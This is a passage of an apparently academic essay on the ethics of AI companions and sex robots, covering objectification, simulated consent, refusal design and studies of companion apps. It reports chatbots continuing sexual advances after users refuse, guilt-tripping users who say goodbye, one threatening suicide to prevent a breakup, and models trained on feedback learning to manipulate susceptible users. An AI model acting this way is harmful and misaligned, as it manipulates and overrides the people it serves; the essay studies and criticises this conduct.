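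The last suggestion is the most interesting because it doesn't require an app to dominate the market. But it seems to prove too little, because an unchallenged remark changes only what the people in that conversation may assume, and the women whom the app supposedly ranks are not in it. The other two sources depend on facts about influence. Holdier and Weirich say only that companions would license subordination if they came to set the standard for romance, and they accept that this permission might fail if society treated the apps as games. So the claim about subordination does need evidence about whether people take companions as a guide to what a partner should be, which is a separate question from whether users become more sexist.

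The claim about objectification is stronger. Holdier and Weirich compare the apps to racist propaganda, which wrongs the people it caricatures even if no viewer acts on it. A cartoonist can wrong people this way without having any authority. Even someone with very liberal views of sex can recognise a demeaning picture of women as a direct wrong. This fills a gap left by Danaher and colleagues, who thought a direct wrong would have to come from a conservative view of sex.

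### Whether a chatbot has any autonomy to deny

Holdier and Weirich accept the objection that a chatbot has no autonomy to deny. But they argue that the portrayal denies a woman's autonomy, because the chatbot plays the part of a woman in a relationship, and any real woman in that position has autonomy.

Nussbaum distinguishes between one character objectifying another and a whole work objectifying people. She thinks a pornographic novel published under the name Laurence St. Clair, for example, objectifies women throughout. The women in it are fictional, so the author has not wronged them, but readers can still object to how he portrays women.

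The answer needs a limit, however, because video games are full of shopkeepers who have no will of their own, and nobody thinks this treats shopkeepers as inferior. Holdier and Weirich could point out that shopkeepers have no comparable history as other people's property, and that no game offers its shopkeeper as a replacement for a real one. Both points seem right, but the second restricts the argument to products that companies present as partners. Orifice.AI, a chatbot joined to a sex toy that was still in development in 2024, is an easy case, since its website called it a replacement for "modern women". An app that presents its characters as fiction is much harder to judge. The same conversation could be objectionable in one product and harmless in the other, depending on how the company describes what it sells.

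### Women with AI boyfriends

Most of this debate assumes that the user is a man and the companion is an artificial woman. Huang, Zou and Huang (2025) studied the reverse in *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, analysing 2,485 posts by women in a forum for human–machine romance on Douban, a Chinese social site. In more than a third of the posts, women admired a gentle, affectionate type of man, whom users call a "milky puppy". Other women preferred a "dominant CEO".

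Several of the women described having a good deal of control over their AI boyfriends. One found the men around her too assertive and gave her AI boyfriend a shy personality. Another told hers every day to help when someone upset her, and after two weeks he had begun asking whether anyone had upset her. A third ignored her AI boyfriend's messages whenever she liked, since he couldn't be hurt.

With AI boyfriends, a man fills the role that worried Holdier and Weirich, and the same features are present. They accept that a system which reinforced the idea of men as mere romantic objects would objectify men, but add that it would be naive to ignore how much more easily an artificial girlfriend fits an old story in which men are in charge. This is a reasonable reply about subordination, since the women on Douban live in a society that calls unmarried women of about 30 "leftover", and a shy AI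 boyfriend does little to lower the position of men there. Some of the women also used their companions to practise turning down sex, and one concluded that refusing shouldn't be difficult. On objectification, though, Hancock's complaint about double standards has some force, because if customising a girlfriend demeans women, customising a boyfriend demeans men, even if the consequences are less serious.

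Huang and colleagues call their finding "compromised resistance" because the women push against traditional roles while coming to depend on an algorithm. The posts end in October 2023 and come from women who chose to write about their relationships, so they show what some users do but not how common it is.

*Fast-Food Intimacy* examined Soul's AI boyfriend through interviews with 15 women and one gay man. Users don't design the chatbot, which comes with a profile as a 188-centimetre entrepreneur looking for "a little princess to spoil". When one woman asked it to slow down, it replied that it was her husband and asked why it couldn't express intimacy. Holdier and Weirich's premise about user control largely fails here, and the concern shifts from how users treat a simulated woman to how the chatbot treats real women.

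One of the researchers kept a diary of her chats with a male AI companion. When she mentioned that she weighed 70 kilograms, the AI said that was impossible, asked her height, and then told her she was "not too fat". She wrote that she felt objectified. The app called another woman by a stranger's name, as if users were interchangeable. When a third woman confided in it at a vulnerable moment, it suggested she buy a virtual "teddy bear ice cream". In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a different companion told a woman, "You look like an idiot."

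A company chose Soul's persona and decided to put sales prompts into intimate conversations, so it may make more sense to say that the company objectifies the user than that the chatbot does, since a program presumably has no attitude towards anyone. A company that uses a customer's distress to sell her a digital gift is treating her as a source of income, which is instrumentality in Nussbaum's sense. The evidence is a handful of accounts from small studies, but it supports a charge of objectification that doesn't depend on a theory of speech acts or a symbolic victim.

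### Irreplaceable companions and companions without gender

Some users do not treat their companions as interchangeable. *My Boyfriend is AI* describes a community whose members bought wedding rings and worked out ways to preserve a partner's character through updates. Holdier and Weirich reply that the design still makes partners interchangeable, whether or not users accept it. They are right about the provider, which can replace a model at any time. But they seem wrong about these users, because Nussbaum's features describe how someone treats a thing, and these users treat their companions as unique.

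This removes only one of the four features, and Nussbaum gives a reason to doubt that it is the worst one. In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, a father and daughter regard their spouses as priceless antiques that they have collected. They treasure their spouses as irreplaceable but still treat them as property, and Nussbaum would call the father and daughter evil more readily than any other characters in her examples. A companion user, however, treasures a product rather than a person, and there is nothing wrong with treasuring an object such as a painting. The objection must therefore be that the product presents devoted ownership as a model of marriage, and it is again strongest where the user or the company takes the marriage seriously.

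The charge of objectifying women is harder to apply to a companion without a gender. Hancock thought sex robots might take abstract, animal-like or mechanical forms, and noted that doll businesses already offered vampire, anime and intersex figures. A text companion needs no body, and few users in the Elon survey had given theirs a gender. Holdier and Weirich's fourth premise fails if the partner is not feminine. Users may still learn from the product that the ideal partner has no will, which is a poor idea of love, but that idea is not about women in particular.

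A user can reintroduce gender by assigning the companion a role, such as "wife". *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) found that giving language models relationship personas increased their bias in some scenarios.

### Likenesses of real people

A companion that imitates a particular person without permission is the clearest case. Scarlett Johansson voiced the AI girlfriend in the 2013 film *Her*. According to Holdier and Weirich, she twice declined OpenAI's request to use her voice for ChatGPT. A comparison reportedly found that one of ChatGPT's voices was closer to hers than to those of 98% of other actors. OpenAI withdrew the voice and denied having tried to imitate her, although its chief executive had posted the single word "her" the day the company released a ChatGPT update in May 2024. If OpenAI did deliberately imitate her, it overrode the stated wishes of a real woman.

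Lancaster (2021), in *Non-consensual personified sexbots*, argues that making a sex robot in someone's image without her consent is wrong in itself, even if she never finds out and nothing bad follows. A man who uses her likeness for his own pleasure with her permission still respects her wishes, but if he does so without it, he treats her as if she had no say. Lancaster does not think all sex robots are wrong, and her argument doesn't depend on any claim about women as a group.

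Lancaster's argument about bodies also applies to companion chatbots, which may have no body but can still represent a particular person through a voice, a name or a collection of old messages. A man who gives a model his former girlfriend's messages and asks it to be her can have a partner who sounds like her and never leaves. The real woman did leave, so he is clearly disregarding her autonomy. The argument applies equally to a woman who recreates a former boyfriend.

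Lancaster relies on the special importance of consent in sexual matters, so her conclusion is strongest for sexual or romantic use. An assistant that reads recipes in an actor's voice may still wrong the actor, but that looks more like taking her work without permission than like a sexual wrong. The actor's consent would remove the objection in either case. Nobody could consent on behalf of all women, so a company cannot answer Holdier and Weirich's objection by getting permission.

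## What a machine's yes or no says about consent

A woman can refuse to let a company sell her likeness, but a companion chatbot that imitates her can't refuse anything in that sense. It presumably has no will, so its "yes" or "no" doesn't give or withhold permission, and ignoring its answer doesn't wrong it. Writers on sex robots still argue about consent because a machine that acts out agreement or refusal might influence how people respond when a real person agrees or refuses.

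### Why sex with a robot is not rape

Most philosophers who write about sexual ethics hold that sex is permissible only with valid consent. This rule explains why nobody may have sex with an animal, a child or an unconscious adult, since none of them can consent. A robot can't consent either, so the rule seems to forbid sex with robots, a conclusion few people accept. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, looks for a way to keep the rule and avoid that conclusion.

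Programming a robot to say "yes" doesn't enable it to consent. A nod or a "yes" counts as valid consent only if the person knows the relevant facts, decides without coercion or other undue influence, and can weigh what the act involves. A robot lacks the mental capacities for this, so Eskens treats both its "yes" and its "no" as empty performances.

Eskens rejects three possible reasons for exempting robots from the rule:

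- They are artificial. But then a person with artificial body parts would have a weaker claim to be asked, which is absurd.
- Nothing can harm them. But sex with an unconscious victim who never finds out and suffers no ill effects is still a serious wrong.
- They fall too far short of the abilities that consent requires. But then it would be less wrong to have sex with someone who can't consent the more severe that person's disability was.

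Eskens argues that robots have no moral status. They feel nothing and have no sense of themselves or their future, so they don't matter for their own sake, and people don't need their permission. Someone under anaesthetic also feels nothing at the time, but unlike a robot, she has had experiences before and will have more.

This argument seems right, and it also applies to companion chatbots because it doesn't depend on having a body. But Eskens considers only robots of the near future and says that making sentient ones for sex might be seriously wrong. The argument also removes only one objection to sex with robots, which could still be wrong because of its effects on women or what it reveals about the user.

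In *Robot sex and consent*, Frank and Nyholm ask whether it is conceivable, possible and desirable for a robot to give real consent. They start from the proposal that the law might one day recognise robots as "electronic persons". They find reasons to answer both yes and no to each question, and the answers depend largely on whether consent requires free will and consciousness.

Desirability looks like the hardest of these for a manufacturer. A robot that could really consent could also refuse, and a customer might then own a being that didn't want to be there. The manufacturer could try to prevent this by making the robot want whatever its owner wants, but then it would be hard to say that nobody had unduly influenced the robot's decision. The rest of the debate concerns machines without a will, for which this problem doesn't arise.

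### Why the signals may matter anyway

Danaher uses two distinctions from the legal theorist Peter Westen to explain how a robot's signals are relevant to consent. The first is between consent as an attitude, which is a person's inner willingness to go along with something, and consent as a performance, which is the outward signal of that willingness. The second is between factual consent, which is what someone actually felt or communicated, and prescriptive consent, which is what society demands before it treats sex as permissible. Combining the distinctions gives four meanings of consent, and people often switch between them when they argue about it.

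Suppose a woman freezes while a man undresses her. She is unwilling but says nothing. If only a "no" counts as refusal, the man can claim that he met the standard, but he can't if the standard requires affirmative consent. Danaher describes the goal as making the required signals match people's actual willingness. This is hard because nobody can observe another person's willingness directly, and societies have often chosen bad signals, such as flirting or style of dress.

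A robot can signal consent or refusal without having any attitude behind the signal. Its signals can still follow or depart from the standard of consent that society demands between people, so a robot can present a bad standard even though no one's consent is at stake.

A text companion can go further than a robot because it can narrate as well as speak. If a robot said no and then went along, an observer would have to guess what the change meant. A chatbot can write that a woman says no while secretly hoping that the man will insist, which is an old excuse for rape. Narration could also do some good, for example by making it plain that a character who says nothing and goes along with sex doesn't want it.

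### Sparrow's dilemma

In *Robots rape and representation*, Robert Sparrow imagines a robot that looks like a woman and can ask for sex, agree to it or refuse it. If the user persists after a "no", the robot backs away, and if he still persists, it struggles and shouts that he is raping it. Sparrow argues that this act represents the rape of a woman, even though the man is, strictly speaking, masturbating. He reasons that giving a machine those lines would be pointless unless they referred to rape, and since nobody can rape a machine, they must refer to raping a woman.

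Something close to this may already be possible. In *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless*, an interview by Bongers (2025), the legal scholar Carlotta Rigotti says of current robots that "you can have them act out a rape scenario."

Sparrow gives three grounds for thinking it wrong to design a robot for this purpose. (Whether the law should forbid it is a separate matter.)

His first reason is that such a robot might affect its users. It pairs rape with sexual pleasure, much as an advertisement pairs a soft drink with a good time, and if it influenced even some men, more women would be raped. Sparrow finds this argument convincing but admits that many people don't, since researchers still disagree about the effects of pornography and violent games. Some people even expect the robots to give dangerous desires a harmless outlet.

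He also sees that the argument might apply too broadly, because it would count against novels and films that depict rape for the audience's pleasure. Replying that robots are more dangerous because they are more realistic would imply that shooting a humanoid police-training target for fun makes someone more likely to commit murder. The comparison with advertising is weak in any case. Soft drink advertisements target people who see nothing wrong with soft drinks, while most men have strong reasons not to commit rape that don't depend on how pleasant it is made to look.

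The second ground is disrespect. Sparrow thinks a robot made for simulated rape endorses rape, much as an advertisement recommends its product even if nobody buys it. He blames the designers more than the users, since a team has to plan, fund and build such a machine over a long period. He has some sympathy for the reply that fantasy should be free from this kind of judgement, because art would be very difficult if every imagined thought counted as a commitment. But people condemn racist images, and he sees no good reason to treat sexist ones differently.

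The third ground is character. Virtue ethics judges people by their settled traits, including what they enjoy as well as what they do. On this view, a man who regularly takes pleasure in acting out rape shows that he is cruel and sexist, even if he never hurts anyone. Unlike the other two, this ground requires neither a prediction about crime nor a theory of what machines express to the public. But it applies only if he enjoys the act as rape, and trying it once wouldn't establish that.

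Sparrow argues that an individual can't decide alone what an act represents, just as a speaker can't decide alone what a sentence means. Even if a user says he desires the robot as a robot and isn't thinking about women, the wider community decides what his act represents. As long as people who desire robots as robots remain a small minority, most others will take a woman-shaped robot to represent a woman.

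Building a robot that can't refuse may not be safer, because Sparrow finds two ways to interpret sex with one. If the standard is how a fully informed observer would apply the definition of rape, sex without any sign of consent represents rape, perhaps of a woman who is drugged or unconscious. It probably doesn't if the standard is what most people would conclude. Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and Britain wouldn't describe it as rape, although he offers no survey.

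Some colleagues suggested to him that a robot's silence should count as refusal only if the robot can simulate consent. He objects that this would reward manufacturers for leaving the words of consent out of the robot's vocabulary.

A manufacturer could remove the uncertainty by having the robot agree every time, but that would recreate Gutiu's ever-consenting partner. Sparrow thinks the belief that women are always available helps to sustain rape. He adds that pornography represents women this way only while someone is watching or reading it, whereas the robot does so for as long as it exists.

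A designer faces a dilemma. Giving the robot the ability to refuse allows some users to act out rape, which Sparrow thinks is entirely predictable even if the designer didn't intend it, but a robot that always agrees presents women as always available. He accepts that benefits to users might weigh against these concerns, but suspects that there may be no ethical way to make a sex robot modelled on a woman. He proposes instead a robot that looks so much like a machine that sex with it represents only sex with a machine.

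### How far the dilemma applies to text

The prediction that some users would override a refusal is plausible for chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a 2019 review, cites older research in which verbal abuse and sexual talk were common when people used conversational programs anonymously. *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health*, which treats chatbots separately from physical sex robots, also links chatbots' consent issues partly to aggressive or abusive users. Neither source shows how often users ignore a character's "no".

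Sparrow's claim about representation is in one way stronger for text, because the meaning of a transcript is less open to argument than the meaning of using a silent doll. If a character says "stop" and the scene continues, the words have their ordinary meaning whatever the user intended. Sparrow's hardest case, the silent robot, also has no close equivalent in text, since a language model has to write some reply.

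But text also makes companions more like fiction, which can depict rape without endorsing it. The likeness is incomplete because a companion's user usually plays a character instead of reading about one. Someone who wants to write a dark story and someone who wants to practise getting past a refusal could still produce similar transcripts. Sparrow's argument from character would condemn only the second person, and a provider often couldn't tell them apart.

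A related objection in *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots* (Peeters and Haselager, 2019) is that, on Sparrow's account, two adults who agree to act out a rape fantasy would apparently be doing wrong too, which not everyone will accept. Peeters and Haselager think the real danger is that the behaviour might become normal outside the agreement, and that partners guard against this by trusting each other and talking throughout. A companion chatbot could imitate the talking by stepping out of character, asking what the user wants from the scene and agreeing on a word that ends it. Its agreement would mean as little as any other machine's "yes", but the user would at least have established beforehand that the chatbot's refusal was make-believe.

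### Refusal as a design feature

Danaher suggested a robot that sometimes refuses, at random, and otherwise agrees clearly. Such a robot would not always agree, but random refusal is a poor model of how people refuse. A person usually says no for a reason, even if she keeps it to herself. If the robot's refusals depend on chance, it makes sense for the user to ask again a minute later. Danaher's proposal also doesn't settle what the robot should do if the user ignores the refusal, which is the part that worries Sparrow.

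Peeters and Haselager want robots that help form good character. They suggest a consent module, software that makes the robot negotiate before sex and lets it decline or stop. They hope practice would build compassion, which they define as caring for another person without losing sight of one's own needs. They note that men and women generally believe discussing consent makes sex less likely, and that practice with a robot might help change this.

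Peeters and Haselager would begin cautiously, with patients who have narcissistic personality disorder and are already in therapy. The robot would learn its responses from recordings of compassionate people, and professionals would supervise. They recognise that some patients might only become better manipulators. They report no trial of the idea, and the experiments they cite in support did not involve sex. In one, people working in groups became more flexible when some members were programs that occasionally made mistakes.

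They also consider when a refusal would be justified. A robot that fetches beer could measure how drunk its owner was and refuse to bring another. They suggest that a sex robot might similarly refuse a user who isn't in control of himself, or who would lose control if the robot complied, though it would have no equivalent of a breath test. This gives the refusal a reason, but one based only on the user's condition, like a bartender's reason for refusing a drunk customer. A partner may refuse someone perfectly sober just because she doesn't want sex, and users most need to learn to accept that kind of refusal.

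In a later talk, *Virtues and vices in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot is real viciousness but kindness to one isn't virtuous, because virtue requires practical wisdom and a wise person pays attention to the difference between representation and reality. This is a reason not to praise a man for being considerate to his robot, but it doesn't refute Peeters and Haselager, whose patients would be practising for their dealings with people. In his earlier paper, Sparrow accepts that such practice might improve behaviour towards people. Only a trial could show whether it does.

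Peeters and Haselager admit they have no solution for a user who ignores the robot's refusal. They mention that the robot could explain itself, alert a therapist or someone close to the user, or close itself up and shut down.

In *The Ethical Design of Sex Robots*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, Mizrak (2024) agrees with Sparrow that a robot which refuses and then lets the user continue is unethical. But Mizrak argues that a robot can refuse without screaming and without letting the user continue. If screaming were the only refusal a robot showed, users might conclude that a woman who didn't scream had agreed.

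Mizrak prefers a robot that shuts down or puts up a barrier. This would teach the user that force doesn't lead to sex, but Mizrak worries that a user accustomed to such robots might think a woman who doesn't stop him is allowing the assault, even though she can't switch herself off as a robot can. To address this, Mizrak proposes notifying supervisors or therapists and, if necessary, banning the user, but acknowledges that this would reduce users' privacy. With a companion chatbot, someone might then report a user for what he typed in an intimate conversation.

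The thesis also sets out what the module should teach: partners communicate with and without words, agreement can be conditional, and either person can withdraw it at any time. As an illustration, Mizrak had Google's Gemini write a year-long programme for a robot called Wild Rose, which politely declines whenever the user doesn't ask first. Mizrak says consent must not become a one-time password, but also expects the robot to agree eventually, since hardly anyone would keep paying for one that refused for a year. If polite requests always succeed in the end, a user could reasonably conclude that politeness works like a password.

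### Four chatbots and the same request

Suppose a companion chatbot is playing a girlfriend who has just come home from a night shift, and the user asks for a sex scene. Four designs would handle the request differently.

The problem with a companion that always agrees to sex is that, over months, the user never hears a "no". Agreement in any single scene isn't a problem, because people do sometimes want sex even after a night shift. Danaher's clear signals of agreement would improve each scene but not change the pattern. This design avoids the side of Sparrow's dilemma in which the user can override a refusal, but it accepts the other side, in which the companion never refuses.

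A companion chatbot might decline a request by saying it is worn out and asking what there is for breakfast. People often refuse indirectly like this, but chatbots also lose track of conversations, so the user may not notice the refusal. If the chatbot keeps changing the subject when he asks again, he gets some practice at hearing "no", though he can go on pestering it for as long as he likes. But its refusals mean very little if it agrees on the fourth request.

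A companion that declines but yields when pressed is the worst of the four. The user gets the same scene he would get from a companion that always agrees, and he also sees a refusal give way to persistence. Sparrow objects on similar grounds to pornography in which women enjoy sex they first refused, since it may lead men to take refusals less seriously. The tests that produced performative refusals from companions suggest that some already behave this way, though probably no company chose this design deliberately. It might arise because an agreeable model responds to each new request without regard to its earlier refusal.

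Still, people change their minds, and a companion that never did would be unrealistic in a different way. A girlfriend who is exhausted in the morning may be interested that evening. It matters whether she changes her mind because her situation has changed or because the user kept asking. A designer could keep a refusal in force until the story has moved on, then have the character raise the subject again herself.

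A companion that declines and ends the scene is the best answer to Sparrow. The character says no, and if the user persists, the program stops writing the scene. This works better for a chatbot than for a robot, whose body stays in the room when it shuts down. A man who carries on then represents something like sex with an unconscious woman, which is what the boy in *Humans* had in mind when he switched the robot off. Mizrak's barrier would need extra machinery, and a determined user might break it. A chatbot leaves no body behind, so the user can only keep typing his own part without replies.

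This makes the refusal effective within the conversation, so the companion can represent a partner who is free to refuse, without giving the user a partner to overpower. Testing is needed to show whether refusals hold in actual products. Even if they did, several problems would remain.

If the user can delete a chatbot's refusal and generate another reply, he can repeat the request until he gets a yes. The company could make refusals harder to undo, but he could still continue the scene on another service.

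Who appears to be refusing also matters. A user who sees a notice that the content breaks the rules learns about the company's policy but nothing about the girlfriend character's wishes. He may even think she would have agreed if the company had let her. A better design would have the character refuse in her own words and the program maintain that refusal.

Mizrak's worry about the wrong lesson also remains, though it is weaker for text. People can leave an online conversation, so a companion that stops replying to a pushy user is a fair model of what a person might do there, but a poor one of what someone can do when she is alone in a room with him.

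Refusals also have a downside for users who meant no harm. Someone acting out a fantasy with safeguards would have the scene cut short, and a lonely person might take the refusal as one more rejection. The program can soften this by ending only the sexual scene and continuing the conversation. A companion that holds to its own character's refusal may still carry on when the user refuses, as some have done.

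## Companions that override the user's refusal

In the examples that worried Gutiu and Sparrow, the man acts and the robot only responds. But a companion chatbot can start a sexual conversation and continue after the user says no. The user, unlike a machine, has a will, so explaining why it is a problem to ignore their refusal doesn't require a theory of simulated consent.

### Complaints about Replika

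For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, researchers at Drexel University collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used software to pick out the negative ones, which left 35,105. They then used an OpenAI model, which flagged 1,040 reviews as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by the app. Human annotators rejected 240 of these as false alarms, leaving 800.

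About 40% of the 800 reviews gave too little detail to classify further. The most common complaint among the rest, made in 177 reviews, was that the chatbot's advances continued even after users said "no" several times or mentioned a partner. In 106 reviews, users reported that the chatbot had sent an unwanted picture or asked for one. Another 79 complained that it turned sexual very early, in one case by the seventh message.

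Replika had features meant to prevent this. Users could vote a reply down, tell the chatbot to stop, or choose a relationship such as friend, mentor or sibling. In 85 reviews, users described these measures failing. One reviewer chose "brother" so that the chatbot wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. Choosing a romantic partner also doesn't mean agreeing to everything that partner might do. Another reviewer, who had paid for the romantic setting, objected that the chatbot "assaults using asterisk roleplay", meaning that it narrated physical acts between asterisks.

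The 800 reviews make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and about 0.5% of all those collected, but neither figure is the rate of harassment among users. Most people never review an app, and those with a grievance are probably more likely to. But the true number of complaints could be higher than 800, because the length limit removed the longest reviews and, after an initial test on 500 reviews, the annotators checked only those the model had flagged. The reviews don't give the user's age or gender, or show what came before the advance. This sample can't support the researchers' claim that users "frequently" experience unsolicited advances.

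Replika's avatars began sending selfies in September 2022. Complaints peaked at just under 3% of a month's reviews, apparently that December (the paper gives the year as 2023, but its data end before then). The peak came just before the press took up the story, so press coverage doesn't explain the rise. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features, which suggests that its own decisions contributed a lot to the complaints.

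Screenshots give a more direct view of what the chatbot wrote. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 35,390 Replika posts and conversation excerpts from 10,149 Reddit users. They found harmful chatbot behaviour in 29% of the posts and excerpts, and harassment was one of its six categories. People post the exchanges that strike them, so this figure doesn't measure how often Replika behaves harmfully either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about all publicly shared conversations, and adds that they can't show whether a chatbot caused any harm that followed.

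### Young adults and teenagers

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* studied 16 young adults who had dated a companion chatbot and could say more about how such behaviour develops. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the study doesn't rely only on their memories.

Several participants described a relationship that quickly became romantic at the companion's prompting. One woman's companion ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and they became a couple. Another woman's companion took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. Nobody had refused in these cases, and some participants liked being pursued.

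In other cases the companion carried on against the user's wishes. During an imaginary dinner, one companion told a woman that she looked delicious and that it couldn't control itself. She told it to stop, and it apologised and then started again. Another woman argued with her companion because it turned every topic to sex, and it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. The same companion acted jealous of a male student who sat next to her in an imaginary lecture. A third woman was visiting her real boyfriend when her companion sent a notification asking why she was with a person and not with it.

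When the woman from the imaginary dinner eventually tried to break up with her companion, it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough that she didn't want to try another AI relationship.

These three women reported most of the worst episodes. A sample of sixteen people can't show how common such behaviour is, especially when some had already posted publicly about their relationships. In their other paper on the same participants, Chen and Hiniker report benefits, including better wellbeing and new social skills, but participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit.

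Teenagers describe similar experiences. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, and used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

One user told a chatbot to stop, and it said it would continue. Another had set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. A third reported that a bot continued its advances after the user said they were underage. Some users dealt with unwanted advances by editing the chatbot's messages, which meant writing the response that their refusal should have produced.

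Nobody verified the posters' ages, and the search terms favoured teenagers who were having trouble. The researchers put 801 posts in a group about gendered and sexual behaviour by chatbots, but this group also includes complaints about stereotypes and wrong pronouns, so it can't be used to count ignored refusals. They worry that a teenager who is still learning about intimacy may conclude that consent is negotiable. The study shows that some users had experiences that could teach this, but it doesn't show that anyone came to believe it.

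### Replies to a goodbye

Saying goodbye is a much milder form of refusal, but it is easier to study because it happens at a definite moment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

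They then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. On the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative by their criteria. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai.

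The replies in the 37% varied widely in seriousness. About a third of the manipulative ones only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. Roughly 50 of the 1,000 replies used the language of physical restraint or implied that the user needed permission to go. No person was trying to leave in any of these exchanges, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

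In the next experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then send it a goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies (the neutral one was worded differently) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

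| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

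Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while the other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant replied. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, often politely. One person told the chatbot to take care of itself too, after it had repeatedly pleaded with them.

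The delays were short, averaging about a minute and a half at most. The participants were paid and had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes. In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so this tactic doesn't seem to depend on attachment. Nobody has tested whether pleading works better on someone who has been with a companion for a year.

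The most worrying result, in the last row of the table, is that the teaser held people longest without making them any more likely to say they would quit. A company may drop the clinging and the arm-grabbing because customers dislike them, but it has no such reason to drop the teaser.

### Why a product would press for intimacy

The best evidence of a commercial cause is how Replika sold sexual content. In 93 of the 800 reviews, the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and then offered a subscription to continue it. Some reviewers received a blurred picture and had to pay to see it clearly. A language model may start flirting without anyone having planned it, but someone at the company had to decide to sell intimate pictures and how the app would offer them. Replika's advertisements in the summer of 2024 still promoted flirting and provocative selfies.

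*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a subtler case, in which a woman's AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay. The company gained from the arguments, but any claim that it designed them to happen would be a guess.

At least one company has also described choosing its chatbot's replies to keep people talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how Chai Research trained a second model on signals from its users' behaviour. The system used this model to score the chatbot's possible replies and rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

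The paper doesn't show that the winning replies were romantic or clingy, though there is some reason to suspect they were. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. A system that selects for length could therefore favor romance. But the finding is a correlation, and people who are already keen may both flirt more and stay longer. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. That was two years later and the system may have changed, but it counts against the simple claim that engagement targets make companions clingy.

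Training on users' approval could have a similar effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models identified and targeted them while behaving properly with everyone else. Averaging results over all users could hide this manipulation.

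Replika's chief executive said in 2021 that the app was using an in-house model tuned on user feedback. If users who enjoyed flirting voted more often than users who disliked it, the model might have become more flirtatious with both groups. Other people's votes could also have outweighed those of one reviewer, whose repeated downvotes seemed to do nothing. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the training data that would confirm it.

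Some unwanted intimacy may have no commercial motive. A persona only instructs the model, so choosing "brother" in a settings menu changes which replies are likely but doesn't block any. A model trained on many romantic scenes may drift back towards them, which could explain why the parent character kept turning sexual.

A persona can also contain traits the user never chose. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character with a mental illness in a novel the woman didn't know. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* concludes that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but this one's possessiveness and threat may have come from the novel. The platform still let it make that threat to a user who wanted to leave.

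De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning produced the farewells they recorded. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave. But it differed from the other apps in both its purpose and how it made money, so the result can't be attributed to either difference alone.

### Is it harassment, and who is responsible?

*AI-induced sexual harassment* applies the phrase in its title to unwanted sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile environment, violates a user's boundaries or causes distress. The word "harassment" is open to objection because harassment is something a person does, usually knowing that it is unwelcome, and a chatbot presumably knows and intends nothing. The researchers accept that the machine has no intent, but think the similarities are strong enough to keep the word.

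They have a good case as far as the user's experience goes. The definition they used to sort the reviews depends on whether sexual behaviour was unwelcome and whether it left someone feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated. Neither test requires a motive, and someone who has said no several times shouldn't have to prove one. Rauh and colleagues likewise count dark patterns, which are interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense, "regardless of designer intent".

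But the word also accuses somebody, and here the lack of intent matters. It is too strong for some of what the definition covers, such as a single clumsy compliment that causes distress. It fits best when the chatbot continues after a clear refusal, or makes advances to someone who has said they are a child. The researchers go further and compare users who put up with advances because they depend on the app with employees whose boss demands sex in return for keeping their job. That seems overstated, since nobody loses their wages by deleting an app, but it has some basis. One reviewer had downloaded Replika to cope with anxiety and wrote that the app had traumatised them.

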